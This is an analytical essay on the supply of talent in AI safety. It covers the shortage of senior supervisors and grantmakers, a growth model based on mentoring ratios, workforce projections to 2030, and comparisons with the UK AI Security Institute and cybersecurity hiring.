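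For the next two or three years the second argument is stronger, at least for experienced people. Employers already find them hardest to hire, and a company that cannot trust its AI systems to check each other needs people who can tell good research from bad. That argument gives much less reason to expand the number of people who can only do what the tools now do. After that, the answer depends on whether AI systems can reliably check one another, which is a problem for safety researchers.

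A company could measure how much AI-written safety research one person can supervise by planting known errors in it, giving reviewers different amounts to check each week, and recording the share of errors they catch. If reviewers who handle ten projects catch nearly as large a share as those who handle two, the company can expand its AI labour without hiring many more people. If the share drops sharply beyond three projects, the number of experienced reviewers limits how much AI labour the company can safely use.

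## How fast capacity can grow

The experienced researchers who would have to check AI systems' work also train newcomers. Employers in AI safety report a shortage of these researchers more often than any other limit on growth.

### Too few people to supervise

In the last quarter of 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that many talented juniors were entering the field but organisations could not absorb them. Mentoring gets worse when a senior researcher takes on too many people, so an organisation may stop hiring juniors even when it has money to spare. It then looks for people who need hardly any supervision, and trusts a reference from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than papers or interviews.

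Each organisation is acting sensibly, but if all of them hire only people who need no training, few people get trained.

Teichman's interviewees found that the hardest skill to develop in people was research taste, the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project manageable and set priorities without constant guidance. A three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone had it or only worked well under close supervision. AI tools make research taste more valuable. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it and someone else has to rewrite it.

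BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar problem at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. The organisations wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. Few people have five years' experience in the field, so they accepted a strong record elsewhere, but they could not compete with big technology companies on salary.

People who run organisations are also scarce. Conor Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists among the hardest people to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. 80,000 Hours' career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* calls managers and operators a significant bottleneck. Research managers are hard to find too, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. For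 senior operations posts, employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in AI safety. One such vacancy can delay several research hires, because nobody has time to recruit or set up the systems a larger staff needs.

The need for managers depends on an organisation's size. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report based on 31 interviews, found that groups with fewer than ten staff wanted researchers who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. If many small groups grow past ten people at about the same time, they will all start looking for managers at once.

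Almost all of this evidence comes from what employers say. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and most published work on hiring needs comes from a few organisations, chiefly MATS and the foundation Coefficient Giving. MATS trains researchers, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter. Nobody has counted the unfilled senior posts or the juniors whom employers turned away for lack of a supervisor.

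Supervision is not the only limit on growth. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had room to grow but that internal headcount rules prevented it. Several leaders in Barnes's survey thought that, for work other than technical research, a talented person with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI safety from a short course or a fellowship. The evidence for a shortage of senior people is therefore strongest for research posts and management.

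### Grantmakers

By a rough estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time in March 2026. The money they distribute is growing much faster than their number. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Assuming a researcher costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $1 billion would fund 2,500 researchers for a year, compared with the 1,100 people on McAleese's lists.

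Luke Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When the foundation hires one person fewer, the money that person would have directed is usually held for another year. The foundation often hires fewer people than it planned in a round, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few had applied. Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote in the advert for that round, which aimed to fill at least ten posts, that its "biggest bottleneck is people, not funding".

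Readers of Muehlhauser's article disputed this. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's count to about 1,400 people and divided it by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. If organisations have about ten staff each, that is about three organisations per grantmaker, and many people in the field work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the number of grantmakers should instead be compared with everyone who could work in the field if funded, because much of the job is finding founders for organisations that do not yet exist.

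The reply describes the job accurately, but it sets no upper limit on the need for grantmakers, just as ISC2's workforce gap set none on the need for security staff. A queue of grantees awaiting review is better evidence of a shortage. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked it. Muehlhauser did not discuss the five, but said that some grantees with room to grow were waiting for an investigation his staff had no time to do. If the foundation published how many proposals are waiting and for how long, outsiders could judge how short of staff it is.

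Alexander also asked why a foundation that needs staff so badly did not hire some of the many bright young people who want the work. Muehlhauser answered that several colleagues had joined straight from university and directed large sums within 18 months, but that he can hire only as many juniors as experienced managers can supervise. Coefficient Giving could also lower its hiring standard. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025) expects that lowering it a lot would do long-term harm, though he acknowledges that the foundation may have struck the wrong balance.

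### A model of supervision

A simple model shows how far supervision can hold back growth:

g = r × (m / T) × e^(−gT) − d

Here g is the yearly growth in senior staff, m is the number of juniors each senior supervises, and T is the number of years a junior takes to become senior. The share of juniors who stay and become senior is r, and d is the share of seniors who leave each year.

If m = 2, T = 4, r = 0.6 and d = 0.08, a field with 100 seniors has places for 200 juniors, and a quarter of them, 50, would finish each year if the field were not growing. Thirty would stay and 8 seniors would leave, for a gain of 22. But the people who finish this year started four years ago, when the field was smaller. If it has been growing at 11 per cent a year, it had only 64 seniors then, with places for 128 juniors. So 32 finish, 19 stay and 8 seniors leave, for a gain of 11, matching the assumed growth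 rate. The term e^(−gT) corrects for the field's smaller size T years ago.

The growth rate g appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved by trial.

| Change to the inputs | Growth in senior staff |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Half as many seniors leave (d = 0.04) | 13.5% |
| More juniors stay and become senior (r = 0.8) | 14% |
| Each senior supervises four juniors (m = 4) | 19.5% |
| Juniors become senior in two years (T = 2) | 27% |

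(The rates are continuous. Over a full year 11 per cent compounds to nearly 12, 19.5 to about 21.5, and 27 to about 31.)

Halving T, the time a junior takes to become senior, speeds growth more than doubling m, the number of juniors each senior trains at once. Both changes double the number of juniors who finish each year per senior, but people who become senior after two years instead of four can also start training others sooner. A funder might therefore gain more by paying for good managers, who can develop juniors faster, than by paying for more training places. This holds only if the people promoted after two years are as good as those promoted after four, since an organisation can also shorten T by simply giving people the title earlier.

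All four inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI safety, though an analyst could estimate most of them from public records. The analyst could count anyone who supervises at least one other researcher as senior. Staff pages and organisation charts would then give m, and the dates on CVs would give T, the time between a first safety job and a first supervisory one. The CVs would also show how many seniors had left the field since the previous year. The input r is the hardest to estimate, because MATS's figure of 80 per cent covers all alumni who work in the field, and many of them may never supervise anyone. Because so much of the field arrived after 2022, the juniors who have already become senior are the ones who did so fastest, and an estimate of T based only on them would be too low.

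In the model, a third of the staff are seniors, so McAleese's 620 technical FTE would include about 207 seniors and places for 413 juniors. Research fellows alone would exceed those places. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish fellowships in 2026, and if each fellowship lasts three months, about 560 fellows would need supervision at any one time. Many mentors work at universities and companies outside his list, which adds some capacity. But seniors who mentor fellows have less time for new employees, and hiring takes up senior time too. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* includes a complaint that applicants for one post might together spend thousands of hours on their applications, which the employer then has to review.

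The model also assumes that all seniors are equally able to supervise and that juniors learn only from seniors in the field, neither of which is quite true. If AI tools take over the work juniors now learn from, m could fall because employers want fewer juniors, or T could rise because beginners get less practice.

### Projections to 2030

If the proportion of seniors stays the same, the whole field grows as fast as its senior staff. The table projects McAleese's 620 technical FTE forward for five years at three rates. The last column assumes that newcomers have no experience in the field and that 8 per cent of all staff leave each year.

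| Growth per year | Basis | Technical FTE in 2030 | Share with at least four years in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | The supervision model | About 1,050 | 47% |
| 21% | McAleese's fitted curve | About 1,600 | 33% |
| 27% | His totals for 2022 and 2025 | About 2,050 | 28% |

At 21 per cent, a third of the staff would have the four years that the model requires of a senior, which is just enough to supervise everyone else if all of them turn out to be good at it. At 27 per cent there would be too few, so each senior would have to take on more juniors, or people would have to start supervising earlier. The field has nevertheless grown at about 27 per cent a year since 2022. It can only have done so by stretching its supervisors or by recruiting people who learned to do research somewhere else, and probably it did both. (Some of the measured growth also comes from groups that McAleese had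 missed before.)

The results are proportional to the starting total. With about 200 safety staff at OpenAI instead of 15, the base would be about 800 and the middle projection about 2,070.

Recruiting experienced people from outside avoids most of the wait. If the field attracted 50 a year from 2026 to 2030 and 8 per cent of them left each year, 213 would remain by 2030. If each of them supervised two juniors, the field would have about 640 more people. Adding these people to the slowest projection gives about 1,700, equivalent to growth of 22 per cent a year. Two-thirds of the gain would be juniors who would otherwise have had no supervisor.

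How quickly such recruits become useful depends on the job. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist posts in weeks, but that the judgement and outside contacts these posts require take years or decades to build. It therefore makes sense to look outside the field for heads of operations and policy leads. The same may be true for security engineers, whose skills transfer well. It is less true for alignment researchers, who need judgement about the field's own problems.

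The other fields would lose 250 experienced people in five years, or about one in 700 of the 183,000 information security analysts in the United States. But AI companies defending their model weights want the top 1 to 5 per cent of analysts, the group RAND found employers competing for. That group would number roughly 1,800 to 9,200, so hiring 250 of them would take 3 to 14 per cent. The hospitals and small firms that lost them could least afford to bid for replacements.

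Consultancies have fewer people to spare. Schons and colleagues estimated that 1,121 experts work there. Recruiting 250 of them would remove more than a fifth, or nearly all if the true number is at the low end of the range. Many of these recruits would also need someone else to direct their research, adding to the demand for supervision. A funder can also hire consultancies by the project without recruiting their staff.

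When companies hire professors, universities train fewer researchers. Suppose a professor who supervises four doctoral students, for six years each, leaves for a company and supervises two juniors there. The university then produces two fewer doctorates every three years. If the professor was already working on AI safety, the field gains nobody and has fewer training places. If the professor worked on something else, the field gains a senior researcher, but in a few years universities will produce fewer of the machine learning graduates that AI safety recruits. A part-time appointment, or a grant that moves the professor's whole group to safety problems, avoids most of that loss.

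AI companies can also draw on their own engineers. Teichman's interviewees said that putting safety research into a working product requires senior software skills and knowledge of the company's systems, so companies fill those posts mainly from their existing staff. Moving these engineers enlarges the safety field. It also slows product work, which people who worry about the pace of AI development may see as a benefit.

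### What happened when organisations grew quickly

Single teams have grown several times faster than any of these projections.

| Group | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | 23 in February 2024 to about 90 in August 2025 | About 150% |
| AISI, technical staff | About 90 in August 2025 to more than 100 in June 2026 | At least 13% |
| Incubator for AI, UK government | 30 in November 2023 to 43 in September 2024 | About 54% |
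| Longview Philanthropy, grantmakers | 4 to 10 in a year | 150% |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety team | Tripled in a year, to three grant investigators | 200% |
| Cybersecurity workforce worldwide, by ISC2's estimates | 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 11.1%, 8.7%, 0.1% |

A team of 23 can quadruple by hiring 70 people from many thousands of candidates, but a profession of five million would have to train most of the people it needed to grow that much. AI safety is between the two. It is small compared with machine learning and software, so it can still grow quickly by recruiting from those fields, but its growth rate should fall as it gets larger. That is a reason to doubt any projection that assumes 27 per cent growth for long.

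The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. A parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament reported that the taskforce had 14 researchers and that the government meant to add more. Ian Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number above 30 in May. Transformer put it at about 90 for August 2025, and by June 2026 AISI was advertising a figure of more than 100.

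It grew this quickly by hiring people who were already senior. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield from Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) reported that the research team had tripled and had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI. If the team still had about 14 members, they averaged more than ten years each. Combined experience is a poor measure of a growing team's quality, though, because every recruit adds to it, even those who lower the average.

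AISI's output suggests that its work stayed good. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts widely cited them. AISI also tested more advanced systems in 2025 than in any earlier year. None of this shows whether the share of existing faults that its tests found rose or fell, which is the ultimate measure of an evaluator's quality.

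The field as a whole gained less than AISI's staff numbers suggest. Irving already led alignment research at Google DeepMind, so his move to government took a senior person from a company. Later in 2026 he was leading Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Each of the three employers could report gaining the same scarce person. The British government plans to expand AISI further. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported an additional £120 million in October 2026.

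The Incubator for AI, a sister unit that builds AI tools for the British civil service, filled more slowly despite having money and approved posts. Civil Service World's *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* reports that it had 43 of a planned 70 people in September 2024, ten months after it began. A planner who had assumed 70 people's work in the first year would have greatly overestimated the unit's capacity.

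In 2013 the American armed forces began building the US Cyber Mission Force, whose teams attack and defend computer networks. They planned 133 teams with about 6,200 people, and in May 2018 the military announced that all 133 were fully operational. That took about five years, the shorter end of the range that RAND gave for drastic measures to produce results. The armed forces could assign people already in uniform, an advantage that no AI company has.

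GAO found in 2019 that many of the teams no longer had all the trained people they needed. Each team had to meet the standard only once to count toward the milestone, but to keep meeting it, the team had to replace every trained person who moved on. A target of 1,600 safety researchers by 2030 could go wrong in the same way if a funder counted people when they were hired and never checked how many stayed or learned to work independently.

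**The cybersecurity profession.** ISC2 estimates that this large workforce grew by about a tenth a year in good times and then stopped growing, although its figure of 8.7 per cent for 2023 is doubtful. Among the countries ISC2 estimated for 2024, Saudi Arabia's workforce grew fastest, at 10.9 per cent, so the 11 per cent growth in the supervision model would be exceptional for a mature profession.

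When growth stopped, teams also stopped taking beginners. In 2024, 31 per cent of respondents had no entry-level staff on their teams and 15 per cent had nobody with one to three years' experience. In the model's terms, m had fallen to zero or near it on many teams, this time for lack of money. The effect will show only after several years, when those teams look for the senior staff that beginners hired now would have become. There is little sign of an immediate loss of quality, since 58 per cent said that staff shortages put their organisation at significant risk, only one point more than in 2023. But this is what staff believe, and surveys of this kind don't measure how many break-ins a fuller team would have stopped.

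**Grantmaking teams.** Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff in the year to late 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Mendel judged that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. This is plausible because the amount granted per grantmaker hardly changed, but he was assessing his own team's work within months, and grants take years to show results. One critic who had spoken to the foundation's staff several times thought most of its grantmakers lacked a deep technical understanding of the hardest alignment problems and so missed good projects.

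Since then the foundation has tried to get more from each person. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. These changes might do little harm if the old steps mostly delayed grants that were clearly good, or they might let weak projects through. The foundation also encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, some of which will go to people already in the field.

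The organisations receiving the money all want to grow at the same time. Kairos, which supports university groups that bring students into AI safety, raised $50 million for two years, doubled its staff in six months and plans to double again in the next six. MATS wants to fill more than 40 posts in a year, which would double its size, according to its job advert *Recruiting Lead*. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Each plan is feasible on its own, but the organisations all need experienced managers and operations staff, and some will hire them from each other.

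Coefficient Giving could test whether its faster decisions are worse by giving outside reviewers a random sample of the proposals it funded in 2024 and 2026, with dates and outcomes removed, and asking them to rate each one. After two years, it could compare the ratings with what the projects achieved. If the 2026 grants did as well as the 2024 grants, that would show the foundation can expand its grantmaking much faster than its staff.
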